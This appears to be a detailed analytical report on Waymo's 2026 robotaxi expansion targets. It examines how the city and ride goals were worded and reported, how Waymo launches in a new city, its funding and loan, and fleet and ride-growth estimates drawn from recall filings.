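# Waymo's 2026 expansion targets: over 20 cities, London and one million weekly rides

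## What is Waymo, and where did it stand at the start of 2026?

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver in the car. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, owns most of it. In February 2026 Waymo said it was preparing service in more than 20 cities, including London, and would give more than one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year. At the time it was giving more than 400,000 a week.

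Waymo began as a secret Google research project in 2009. The project aimed to make roads safer "by removing the driver entirely", according to the project page *Waymo* from X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental technology. In December 2016 it became a separate Alphabet business under its present name, which stands for "a new way forward in mobility" (Waymo, 2016). Newsday reported in July 2025 that Waymo had opened its first driverless service for the public in Phoenix, Arizona, nearly five years earlier. The company has two chief executives, Tekedra Mawakana, who leads the business side, and Dmitri Dolgov, who concentrates on the technology, according to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal carried in February 2026.

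To order a ride, a passenger opens the Waymo app, enters a destination and waits for a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo picks up and drops off passengers only within its service area, a mapped part of the city. The passenger pays a fare. Ludlow and Kirchfeld (2026) reported in *Waymo seeking about $16 billion near $110 billion valuation* that riders in Austin and Atlanta book through the Uber app instead.

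### How Waymo enters a city

A robotaxi company can work in a city for a year before any resident gets a ride. Waymo first maps the streets, then tests its software with a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel ready to take over. A car with a safety driver is not driverless, even if the software does all the steering. Waymo then begins driverless testing, with the driver's seat empty and no public passengers. After that it admits people in batches from a waiting list (invitation-only service), and finally it lets anyone with the app hail a car (open service). Waymo completed all these stages in Dallas between the early summer of 2025 and August 2026.

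Waymo employees first drove the cars manually around downtown Dallas, on a visit planned to last through June 2025. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Coming to Dallas* described the visit as one stop on a ten-city "road trip" meant to expose the technology to unfamiliar weather and street layouts. Waymo told the newspaper that it had no imminent plan to offer rides in Dallas, but in July it announced a 2026 launch there in *Introducing our next city* (2025). A mapping visit therefore doesn't commit Waymo to launching in a city, though a launch plan can follow within weeks.

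During the second half of 2025, the software took over the driving with a human still behind the wheel. According to FOX 4's *Waymo demonstrates self-driving ride-share ahead of 2026 Dallas launch*, this stage was for learning local traffic patterns, road design and how signals behave. Waymo described its general method in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Engineers compare the software's driving in the new city with a baseline from cities where it already works, adjust it for any local peculiarities they find, test the new version in simulation and on the road, and then send it to the cars. The company added, without publishing figures, that these peculiarities "are becoming fewer with every city". A plan to enter many cities at once depends heavily on that claim, because it means each new city should take less engineering than the last.

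On 18 November 2025, Waymo announced that it would remove safety drivers from its cars in five cities. It would start in Miami that day and follow in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando "over the coming weeks". At first, only Waymo employees would ride in the Dallas cars, around downtown and near Love Field airport, Axios reported in *Waymo's driverless cars to hit Dallas roads soon* (2025).

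On 24 February 2026, Waymo opened its service to invited members of the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, the first time it had started in several cities on one day. Tens of thousands of people in the four cities had already downloaded the app, and the company wrote in *Ready to Ride* (2026) that it would invite them "on a rolling basis". Admitting riders in batches lets Waymo limit demand to what the local fleet can carry.

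Open service followed on 4 August. By then, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), nearly 150,000 people from the Dallas interest list had ridden, so the invitation-only stage was much larger than a pilot. The service area was still modest, at 50 square miles of central Dallas according to Dallas Innovates, from Northwest Highway down to the Bishop Arts District and parts of South Dallas. It did not yet include the airport terminals, where driverless testing was under way, or the freeways, where that testing was about to begin. Waymo repeats the later stages for each new kind of road in a city that is already open.

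In Dallas, Waymo took roughly nine months to go from its first manually driven cars to its first public riders, and more than five additional months to open the service to everyone. The process can take much longer elsewhere, especially where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In February 2026, for example, Waymo had a permit to test in New York City with a human operator, but no rules there provided for driverless service. The count of cities Waymo serves also depends on which stage qualifies. Waymo included Dallas among its ten "commercial metro areas" from the day it sent the first invitations, when riders still needed an invitation to hail a car.

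### What the car needs around it

Waymo calls its combination of sensors, computers and software the "Waymo Driver". It uses three main kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance with laser light and builds a three-dimensional picture of the car's surroundings, up to 300 meters away according to Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*. Cameras supply finer visual detail, and radar measures objects' distance and speed, including in rain and fog. Most of the cars in service in early 2026 were electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs carrying the fifth generation of this equipment. That February, Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with a sixth generation, built to cost less, fit several vehicle models and cope with extreme winter weather. By Electrek's count, it has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars on the Jaguars.

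The software also relies on detailed maps that Waymo makes itself. Automotive Dive explained that the system compares the map with live sensor data to work out precisely where the car is. The service area has a boundary because the software depends on these maps.

Electric taxis that run around the clock need depots where they can be charged, cleaned and repaired. In Dallas, the car-rental company Avis runs the depots and does this work for Waymo. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a renovation for an Avis and Waymo maintenance facility on Viceroy Drive, with an estimated cost of $3.8 million and work scheduled from 2 February to 2 July 2026. On that schedule, the work would start three weeks before the first public rides in Dallas and end a month before open service. Each new city also needs its own mechanics, cleaners,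 electricians and security staff.

Staff outside the car provide remote assistance when the car encounters a situation it cannot resolve alone. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. The fullest public account is Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned several companies about the practice. When a scene is ambiguous, the software sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent with the right certification answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, and the software uses or rejects the advice. The agent then returns to the pool and may help a different car next. An exchange takes seconds, and the car's own system stays in charge of the driving. Waymo wrote that in the "vast majority" of cases the software resolves the matter before an agent replies.

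The agents do not steer the cars, but Waymo disclosed one tool that comes close. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles an hour. As of the letter's date, nobody had used it outside training.

About 70 agents were on duty at any one time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That is far too few for constant supervision, which supports Waymo's statement that nobody watches the cars continuously. Roughly half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and only the American staff handle collisions and dealings with the police. The staffing ratio does not show how often the cars need help. Markey had asked for that number, but Waymo replied that it keeps detailed internal figures and did not provide any. In March, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road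 safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance across the industry, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The position in early 2026

Before the four openings of 24 February, Waymo carried passengers in six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin (Liedtke, Associated Press). Miami had opened only in January. In Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, the cars also took passengers on freeways (Waymo, 2025).

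Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. (Mawakana said in a television interview that trips had "quadrupled", but the company's written announcement gives the lower figure.) It passed 20 million rides in total that December, so about three quarters of all its rides took place in 2025. The year's rides averaged about 290,000 a week, and the pace rose during the year. Waymo reported over 250,000 paid trips a week in July 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when its cars were driving more than four million miles a week to provide them. Its letter to Markey specifies that the 400,000 are paid trips, so the figure is a fair starting point for the one-million target.

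The size of the fleet in early 2026 is less clear. Waymo (2025) counted over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025. In February 2026, Molla, of the news site Sherwood, wrote of "more than 2,500 fully driverless vehicles on the road", while Waymo gave 3,000 in *Advice, not control* (2026) and "over 3,000" in the letter to Markey.

The lower figure goes back to a November 2025 article on CarbonCredits.com, *Waymo Hits 2,500 Robotaxis in US, Shaping the Future of Driverless Rides*, which split the fleet among the five cities then open. San Francisco had 800 to 1,000 cars, Los Angeles 700, Phoenix 500, Austin 200 and Atlanta about 100. Growth over the winter does not explain the gap, because Waymo already had more than 3,000 cars that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns a software fault around stopped school buses, lists 3,067 vehicles that Waymo owned and had updated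 between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered every car that had the faulty software and was capable of driverless operation, whether or not it carried paying passengers.

Most likely, 2,500 approximates the cars serving the public in those five cities, and 3,000 is the whole driverless-capable fleet, including test cars. This inference doesn't fit Waymo's letter perfectly, because the letter places all 3,000 vehicles in "six major U.S. cities". Still, 3,000 is the better baseline because it comes from Waymo, which owns the cars, and agrees with what the company told a federal regulator.

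### The $16 billion round

On 2 February 2026 Waymo announced in *Accelerating our global growth* that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, called it Waymo's largest round to date. The valuation is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so investors valued the existing business at $110 billion. In the previous round, in October 2024, they had valued the company at somewhat more than $45 billion.

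The investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital led the round alongside Alphabet, Waymo's parent, which supplied most of the money. Ludlow and Kirchfeld had reported the day before, citing anonymous sources, that Alphabet would put in about $13 billion. Waymo confirmed Alphabet's participation but gave no exact terms, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Alphabet stated in its quarterly results that it had funded the "significant majority" of the round, which is consistent with $13 billion and is the closest the company has come to confirming that figure. If the figure is right, outside investors supplied about $3 billion, and the $126 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what the open market thinks Waymo is worth than the headline suggests.

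Waymo said the money would go toward more cars, more staff and service in more cities, in the United States and abroad. Liedtke (2026), in *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*, wrote that it was meant to help Waymo expand beyond the six metropolitan areas to more than 20 other cities, including London and Tokyo. The company did not say how it would divide the money between vehicles and launches in new cities.

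## What exactly did Waymo promise?

Waymo stated its two targets several times between October 2025 and February 2026, and the wording changed. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes Mawakana giving the ride target at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference, in October 2025. The company included both targets in its year-end post, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025).

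Four more statements followed in February 2026. Waymo described its city plans on the 2nd, when it announced the $16 billion funding round. Pichai told investors about new markets on the *Q4 earnings call* on the 4th. Mawakana gave Bloomberg Television an interview on the 11th, and Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's written report of it. Waymo published another statement from Mawakana on the 24th, when it opened in four cities.

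| Date | Speaker | Cities | Weekly rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mawakana, quoted by Technology Magazine | No figure | "you should expect us to be offering one million trips per week" by the end of 2026 |
| December 2025 | Waymo | "early groundwork for ride-hailing operations in over 20 additional cities in 2026" | One million, "on a path to hit every week by the end of 2026" |
| 2 February 2026 | Waymo | "laying the groundwork" in "over 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London" | No target |
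| 4 February 2026 | Pichai | Waymo would "soon expand its service" to several more American cities, Britain and Japan | No target |
| 11 February 2026 | Mawakana, paraphrased by Bloomberg in Claims Journal | "expand testing and launch new commercial services across 20 cities this year" | Over one million by the end of the year, both "paid" and "in the US" |
| 24 February 2026 | Mawakana, in a post by Waymo | "groundwork for service in 20+ cities" | "on track to serve over one million rides per week" by the end of the year |

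### What "groundwork" means

Taken literally, Waymo's sentence of 2 February describes groundwork already under way and gives no number of launches. Laying the groundwork for a taxi service can mean mapping streets, testing cars, renting a depot or talking to regulators, all of which a company can do without carrying passengers.

The words "in 2026" could apply to either the groundwork or the ride-hailing operations. In the December version, Waymo was already laying the groundwork in 2025, so "in 2026" more naturally applied to the operations, which would mean Waymo intended to start giving rides in those cities during 2026. By February, both readings were equally natural. Even if Waymo meant operations in 2026, it said only that it was preparing for them.

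Other parts of the 2 February announcement went further. Waymo wrote that it was focused on bringing its technology "to even more cities this year across the United States and internationally", which implies launches in 2026 but not how many. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, one of the lead investors, described an expansion "to 20 additional cities and beyond" without giving a date. A reader could easily combine the two statements into 20 launches in 2026, but that claim doesn't appear in any single sentence of the announcement.

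The launches Waymo had scheduled for 2026 also fell well short of 20. According to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, Waymo planned to begin service that year in Nashville, Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando opened two weeks after the interview, bringing the number of new American cities to ten. London and Tokyo make 12, but "over 20 additional cities" means at least 21. Bloomberg may have left out some planned launches, but probably not nine. Waymo most likely wrote "groundwork" because it did not expect every city on its list to open in 2026.

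### Twenty more cities, or twenty in all?

On 2 February Waymo was carrying the public in six metropolitan areas, so more than 20 additional cities would bring the total to at least 27. Three weeks later Mawakana spoke of "20+ cities", without the word "additional". If she meant the total, 21 would be enough, and Waymo already had ten by its own count when she spoke.

She may have shortened the phrase. Waymo did not attach a list of cities to either statement, so the wording alone cannot settle the question. The company had also used "over 20 additional cities" in both December and February, although Miami had opened in between, which suggests a round number rather than a count from a fixed list.

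Bloomberg's version differs again. Its figure of 20 cities includes cities where Waymo would only test its cars as well as commercial launches, and Bloomberg does not say how many are in each group. The figure also comes from the journalist's paraphrase, not a direct quotation from Mawakana, so it is weak evidence that she promised 20 launches.

### How the news reported the city plan

Many readers saw a stronger version of the plan. The day after the announcement, *Waymo Raises $16B to Support Global Expansion* (Goulart, 2026) reported that Waymo had "plans to launch in more than 20 additional cities in 2026". A day later, *Waymo Expanding to 20+ Cities in 2026, Including Tokyo and London* (eWeek, 2026) opened with plans to roll out service in more than 20 new cities that year, though it quoted Waymo's original sentence about groundwork a few lines further down.

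Another account, Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion*, treated 20 as the total, saying the service aimed to reach about 20 metropolitan areas within a year, including London. However, the article is unreliable on the number of markets, because it gives Waymo's existing markets as ten cities in one paragraph and six metropolitan areas in the next.

Liedtke, writing for the Associated Press, kept closer to the source, saying that Waymo was "gearing up to enter more than 20 other cities" but giving no deadline. The stronger version was still in use on 30 October, when Hong (2026) wrote in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the February funding was to help Waymo expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026.

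Waymo did not promise public rides in more than 20 new cities by the end of December. Someone who followed the story through the press could reasonably have expected them, and Waymo's own announcement was easy to misread that way.

### What counts toward one million rides?

The ride target is much more consistent. Each time Waymo or Mawakana stated it, the target was one million rides a week by the end of 2026. The only change was from "one million" in 2025 to "over one million" in February. The phrases "you should expect", "on a path" and "on track" make it a forecast rather than a guarantee, though Waymo itself decides how many cars to put on the road and where.

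According to Bloomberg's report, the target counts only paid rides in the United States. Neither limit appears in Mawakana's quoted words or in Waymo's posts, but both are sensible. The 400,000 weekly rides Waymo started from were paid trips, so measuring progress from that baseline means counting only paid trips at the end of the year.

Limiting the target to the United States made no difference in February, when all of Waymo's public service was there. The limit would matter only if Waymo began charging for rides abroad and its American rides fell so little short of one million a week that a small foreign service could make up the difference.

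Waymo also only has to reach the weekly target by the end of 2026, which is far easier than averaging a million rides a week all year. That average would require 52 million rides, compared with the 15 million Waymo gave in 2025. Waymo could give well under half of the 52 million and still meet the target in December.

It is less clear whether a single week with one million rides would meet the target. In December 2025 Waymo wrote of reaching the number "every week", which suggests it would sustain that level. Mawakana's "over one million rides per week" also reads most naturally as a regular volume. But neither statement includes a required number of consecutive weeks, and the year-end deadline leaves little time to show that the level has held.

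### Did Waymo or Alphabet change the targets later?

The ride target was still current in the spring of 2026, when InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* repeated it and attributed it to one of the co-chief executives. Waymo's website at the time listed 21 cities, including New York, London and Chicago, as "Up Next", a label that set no deadline. At least ten metropolitan areas were already open, so Waymo's long-term ambition was to serve more than 30.

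Alphabet's executives said less about the targets as the year went on. In April, Pichai (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) reported more than 500,000 rides a week and 11 American cities and said Waymo was "on a great trajectory", but did not mention one million rides or 20 cities. On 22 July, Pichai (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) discussed Waymo's new vehicle, the Ojai, but mentioned neither target and gave no weekly ride figure. The forecasting site FutureSearch reports that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its 28 October call either.

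Pichai's silence on the targets is weak evidence that Alphabet had given up on them, since he hadn't mentioned them in February either. His omission of a ride figure is more significant, because he had given one in both February and April, when it was rising, and the company would have had good reason to announce it if it had since passed another round number.

Waymo's public language in October was ambitious but unspecific. Announcing a $5 billion loan, it said the money would "accelerate the continued expansion" of its service in the United States and abroad. The sentence, which Hong quoted, gives no number of rides or cities. The same month, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, up from roughly 4,000. Semafor cited unnamed people familiar with the plans. Their account suggests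 that Waymo still hoped to grow very quickly late in the year, but a plan for more cars is not a renewed promise about rides.

As of early December 2026, neither Waymo nor Alphabet is known to have publicly withdrawn or lowered either target. Mawakana came closest to softening one on 24 February, when her statement omitted the word "additional", but that may just have been shorthand.

### How to judge the targets

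Because the city plan has three plausible readings, it needs three tests. London and the ride target need one each.

| Target | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in total | Public service in at least 21 cities, including the six open on 2 February | The reading in Free Malaysia Today, with "20+" as the total |
| New cities, service | Public service in at least 21 cities that were not open on 2 February | The reading in most of the news reports |
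| New cities, groundwork | Mapping or testing for a planned service in at least 21 cities that were not open on 2 February | The literal wording of Waymo's posts |
| London | A driverless ride for a member of the public during 2026 | Waymo's plan for public service there in 2026 |
| Rides | More than one million paid rides in the United States in one week by 31 December 2026 | Mawakana's forecast, with the limits Bloomberg reported |

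For the two service tests, a city counts once Waymo gives its first driverless rides there to invited members of the public. Waymo uses the same rule to count its commercial metropolitan areas, and it counts a region such as the San Francisco Bay Area as a single area. A stricter rule would count a city only once service is open to everyone. London and Tokyo count as new cities, as American cities do.

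Miami opened in January, before the 2 February announcement, so it does not count as new. In April, Pichai included it in his "six new cities so far in 2026", so his figure is one higher than a count that starts from the announcement.

The groundwork test is the fairest measure of what Waymo wrote, but also the easiest to pass, because Waymo said it was already laying the groundwork and no outsider can say exactly how much mapping or testing is enough. Passing it would show that Waymo was preparing on the scale it described, but not that people in those cities could hail a car, which the two service tests measure.

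London needs its own test because Waymo had made a more definite promise there. Technology Magazine reported in 2025 that the company planned to start public service in the city in 2026. Waymo would pass the test by giving a member of the public, even an invited one, a ride with no safety driver aboard. Driverless trips for its own employees would not count. Waymo named Tokyo in the same sentence as London on 2 February, but Tokyo counts only toward the city totals.

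The ride test is deliberately lenient, since Waymo would pass it with a single week of one million rides. FutureSearch expects Alphabet's next earnings call in late January or early February 2027, so Waymo could reach one million in the last week of December and not report it until weeks later.

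## What would it take to reach one million rides a week?

Waymo can raise its weekly rides by running more cars or by getting more rides out of each car:

weekly rides = vehicles in service × rides per vehicle per day × 7

In February 2026 Waymo gave about 400,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 vehicles. Each vehicle therefore averaged about 133 rides a week, or 19 a day. At that rate, one million rides a week would take about 7,500 vehicles, two and a half times as many as Waymo had.

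If only 2,500 of the vehicles were serving the public, each averaged 160 rides a week, or about 23 a day. At that rate, one million rides a week would take 6,250 vehicles. Waymo also needs cars for testing, which the 2,500 probably leaves out. If test cars stayed at one sixth of the fleet, as the two counts imply, Waymo would again need 7,500 vehicles in all.

If the fleet stayed at 3,000 vehicles, each would have to give about 48 rides a day, or one every half hour, day and night, including the time needed to reach passengers and to charge and clean the car.

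| Fleet | Rides per vehicle per day | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (February 2026) | 19 | 400,000 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 1 million |
| 4,488 (November 2026) | 19 | about 600,000 |
| 4,488 | 32 | 1 million |
| 6,250 (cars serving the public only) | 23 | 1 million |
| 7,500 | 19 | 1 million |

### How fast did Waymo have to grow?

Waymo would need to multiply its weekly rides by 2.5, from 400,000 in early February to one million by the end of December. That requires compound growth of about 9% a month for just under 11 months.

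Waymo had been growing at little more than half the rate it needed to reach one million weekly rides by the end of 2026. Weekly rides rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to 400,000 in February 2026, which FutureSearch puts at roughly 5% a month. At that pace, Waymo would have ended 2026 at about 680,000 rides a week and reached one million around the end of August 2027. To meet the target, it had to add 600,000 weekly rides in eleven months, after adding 150,000 in the previous ten or so.

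In late March Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week, InsideEVs reported, compared with the roughly 460,000 it would have reached by growing steadily at 9% a month. To reach one million by the end of December, it then needed to grow by a little under 8% a month. The jump may look faster than it was because Waymo publishes round numbers, and "more than 400,000" in February could have meant 430,000.

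### How many rides can one car give?

Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in February to provide those 400,000 rides, or about ten miles per ride. A car giving 19 rides a day drove about 190 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a plausible speed for city traffic with some freeway driving, that takes nine and a half hours. At 48 rides a day, the same car would drive about 480 miles, which would take about 24 hours and leave no time to charge. So Waymo could not have reached one million rides a week with 3,000 cars unless trips became much shorter or faster.

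If a car can complete two rides an hour, giving 32 rides a day would take about 16 hours of driving. The remaining eight hours might be enough for everything else if demand were even through the day and night, but it isn't, and a taxi fleet has to be large enough for the busiest hour. One million rides a week is about 143,000 a day, which about 3,000 cars could handle at the same rate if demand were perfectly even. If 8% of the day's passengers wanted to travel in the same hour, Waymo would need about 5,700 cars for that hour, and many of them would be idle at four in the morning.

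Waymo can charge and clean its cars most easily when demand is low. It told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service there, that its whole fleet is electric, so every car has to stop carrying passengers to charge. If most of the fleet charges at night, Waymo needs enough chargers for all those cars at once. With fewer chargers, some cars have to charge while passengers are waiting.

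Longer trips reduce the number of rides a car can give in a day. Freeways can make a long trip faster, but they also attract longer trips, so they could raise or lower the number of rides per car.

Waymo also has to balance rides per car against waiting times. When most cars are busy, the nearest free one may be far away, so the passenger waits longer and may choose another taxi, and the robotaxi drives more empty miles to the pickup. Spare cars shorten the wait but lower the average rides per car. Waymo can send idle cars toward places where it expects demand, but this also uses time and battery charge.

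Opening new cities makes the average harder to raise. Before a service opens, its test cars carry no paying passengers. From the first day of service, Waymo needs enough cars to keep waits reasonable, even though it is still admitting riders in batches. The city plan and the ride target therefore competed for the same vehicles, at least in the short run.

The available figures don't show that each car became busier. In May 2025 Waymo had over 1,500 vehicles and gave about 250,000 rides a week, or up to 24 per vehicle per day. By February 2026 the average was 19 for the whole fleet, or 23 if only 2,500 cars were serving the public. The 500,000 rides announced in March also average about 19 a day per vehicle, using a fleet count from 20 April. The ride and fleet figures come from slightly different dates, so small changes mean little. Still, Waymo seems to have grown by adding cars, which makes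 7,500 a reasonable estimate of the fleet it needed.

### How large did the fleet become?

Recall filings are the best public record of Waymo's fleet size. A company that recalls a vehicle or its equipment must tell NHTSA how many units may have the fault. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and runs similar software on them, so a software recall can cover nearly every car it has.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed in June 2024, lists 672 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212. Waymo submitted that report in May 2025, but it covers software that Waymo had replaced in November 2024. The count for November 2025 was 3,067, close to the 3,000 that Waymo gave in February 2026.

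| Date of count | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | Fifth-generation system with older software |
| November 2024 | 1,212 | Fifth-generation system with older software |
| November 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation, capable of driverless operation |
| 20 April 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation, capable of driverless operation |
| May 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation, capable of driverless freeway operation |
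| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation |

Waymo's fleet in June 2026 was probably somewhat larger than the 3,871 vehicles often reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted that month, gives that number only for fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It leaves out the new Zeekr vans, which had just entered service with the sixth-generation system, as InsideEVs noted in *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

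The November figure comes from press accounts of NHTSA's recall notices. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems and concludes that each of the two recalls appears to cover the whole driverless fleet. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻, reports the same number for one of the recalls and says it covers cars with software older than a 17 September update. Cars that joined the fleet later with newer software might not be included, so 4,488 could be slightly low.

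The November count of 4,488 is best compared with the 3,791 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because that filing also covers both generations and every vehicle capable of driverless operation. The fleet grew 18% between the two counts, which is between 2% and 3% a month over about seven months. If the November count actually describes the fleet in mid-September, growth was a little over 3% a month. Either way, Waymo's fleet was growing far more slowly than the 9% a month it needed if each car stayed equally busy. At 9% a month, a fleet of 3,000 in February would have passed 6,500 by mid-November.

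### The reported plans for 8,000 and 20,000 cars

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), published by Semafor on 19 October 2026, reported that Waymo wanted 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 at the time. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) relayed the interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and added that Waymo had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The 4,000 is probably rounded or a count of the cars then in service.

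If Waymo reached its aim of 8,000 vehicles, 19 rides a day each would give about 1.06 million rides a week, and 18 would still give just over one million. This close match suggests that the company was planning its fleet around the ride target, although Semafor's report, as relayed by Reuters, does not make that connection.

To grow its fleet from 4,000 to 8,000 vehicles between 19 October and 31 December, Waymo would have to add about 55 a day. From April to November, it added three to five a day. Starting from the recall count of 4,488, it would still need about 3,500 more vehicles in the last few weeks of the year. A car that enters service on 30 December would also contribute few rides toward the weekly target before the year ends.

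To reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the fleet would have to grow nearly 12% a month from October 2026. At 19 rides per vehicle per day, it could then provide almost 2.7 million rides a week. To keep the cars that busy, Waymo would need more than six times as many weekly riders as it had in February.

### Where do the cars come from?

Most of the fleet consists of Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, which Jaguar stopped making in December 2024, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Waymo kept adding cars with its fifth-generation system until at least May 2026, so it must have been fitting the system to Jaguars built earlier. Because the supply of those cars is finite, Waymo needs other vehicles to keep growing.

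The first replacement is the Ojai, an electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. It entered service in June 2026 with Waymo's sixth-generation system. By 19 August, every rider in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use it (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

Few Ojais seem to have been running by November. If Waymo had kept all 3,871 Jaguars from the June filing, the total of 4,488 would include only about 600 other vehicles. That number could be higher if Waymo has retired some Jaguars, or lower if it has added more.

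Yet Waymo planned to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026, Herger wrote, citing the New York Post. With the Jaguars, that would make almost 9,000 vehicles, enough for the reported aim of 8,000. If the imports arrive on schedule, the harder part will be getting the vans onto the road. Before each one can carry riders, Waymo must add sensors and computers, check that the system works, and find depot space, chargers and staff for it.

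American trade rules make this supply expensive and uncertain. Herger reports a 127.5% tariff on Chinese vehicles, which more than doubles the cost of importing a van. A separate rule bans imports of Chinese and Russian cars with software that connects them to outside networks or drives them. Waymo installs its own driving system, so it can presumably comply by importing vans without the banned software. But it depends on a supplier whose products the US government is trying to keep off American roads, and a stricter rule could cut off new deliveries.

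Even with the tariff, the Ojai appears to be much cheaper than the Jaguar. Herger gives estimates of $98,000 to $115,000 for a Zeekr with Waymo's equipment and $200,000 for a Jaguar, without naming a source. These figures are rough, but a large saving is plausible because Waymo designed the sixth-generation system to cost less and use fewer sensors.

The third model, the electric Ioniq 5 from South Korea's Hyundai, gives Waymo a source of vehicles outside China. Hyundai has said it plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, according to Stumpf, who gives no delivery schedule. Herger wrote in October that people had spotted very few of them so far, and FutureSearch expects new Hyundai vehicles to join the fleet in December. That is too late for them to contribute much to the 2026 ride target.

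They matter far more for the 2027 plan. With the Jaguars and the 5,100 Zeekrs, Waymo would still be about 11,000 vehicles short of 20,000. It would have to import many more vans under the 127.5% tariff or get most of the rest from Hyundai, which has barely begun to supply the fleet.

### The $5 billion loan

On 8 October 2026 Waymo announced that it had borrowed $5 billion, its first debt financing. The investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan, and ten other lenders joined (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). Two of the ten, T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, had also invested in the February funding round (Coverager, *Waymo raises $16 billion*).

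Lenders were willing to provide considerably more than the little over $3 billion Waymo first sought. They charged a substantial 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to the Bloomberg report that Dina cites. On $5 billion, that margin alone costs about $260 million a year, which is about $5 a ride at one million rides a week, or $10 at half a million.

DiMauro reported that some of the loan would pay for the larger fleet. Expanding the November fleet to 7,500 would take roughly 3,000 more vehicles, which would cost $300 million to $350 million at Herger's estimated price for a Zeekr. Growing to 20,000 would cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, about a third of the loan. With the $16 billion from February, Waymo could afford the vehicles for one million rides a week well before it took out the loan.

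## How many rides a week was Waymo giving by late 2026?

In mid-November 2026 Waymo said it was giving "over half a million" rides a week, hardly more than the 500,000 it had announced in March. Official data from California suggest that it gave between 540,000 and 630,000 rides a week across the country in September, somewhat more than half its year-end target.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its ride figures irregularly and in round numbers. In May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. By late March 2026 it was giving 500,000 a week, ten times as many.

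| Date | Paid rides a week | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 16% |
| Early February 2026 | over 400,000 | 5% |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | 14% |
| Mid-November 2026 | "over half a million" | Unknown |

The 14% growth rate for early 2026 is probably too high. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Waymo was giving roughly 450,000 weekly rides by December 2025. If so, "more than 400,000" was an understatement in February, and Waymo took over three months to grow from 450,000 to 500,000, or about 3% a month.

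Alphabet has given no weekly figure since its April earnings call. Hong wrote about the October results two days after they came out and repeated only the February figure of 400,000 rides a week.

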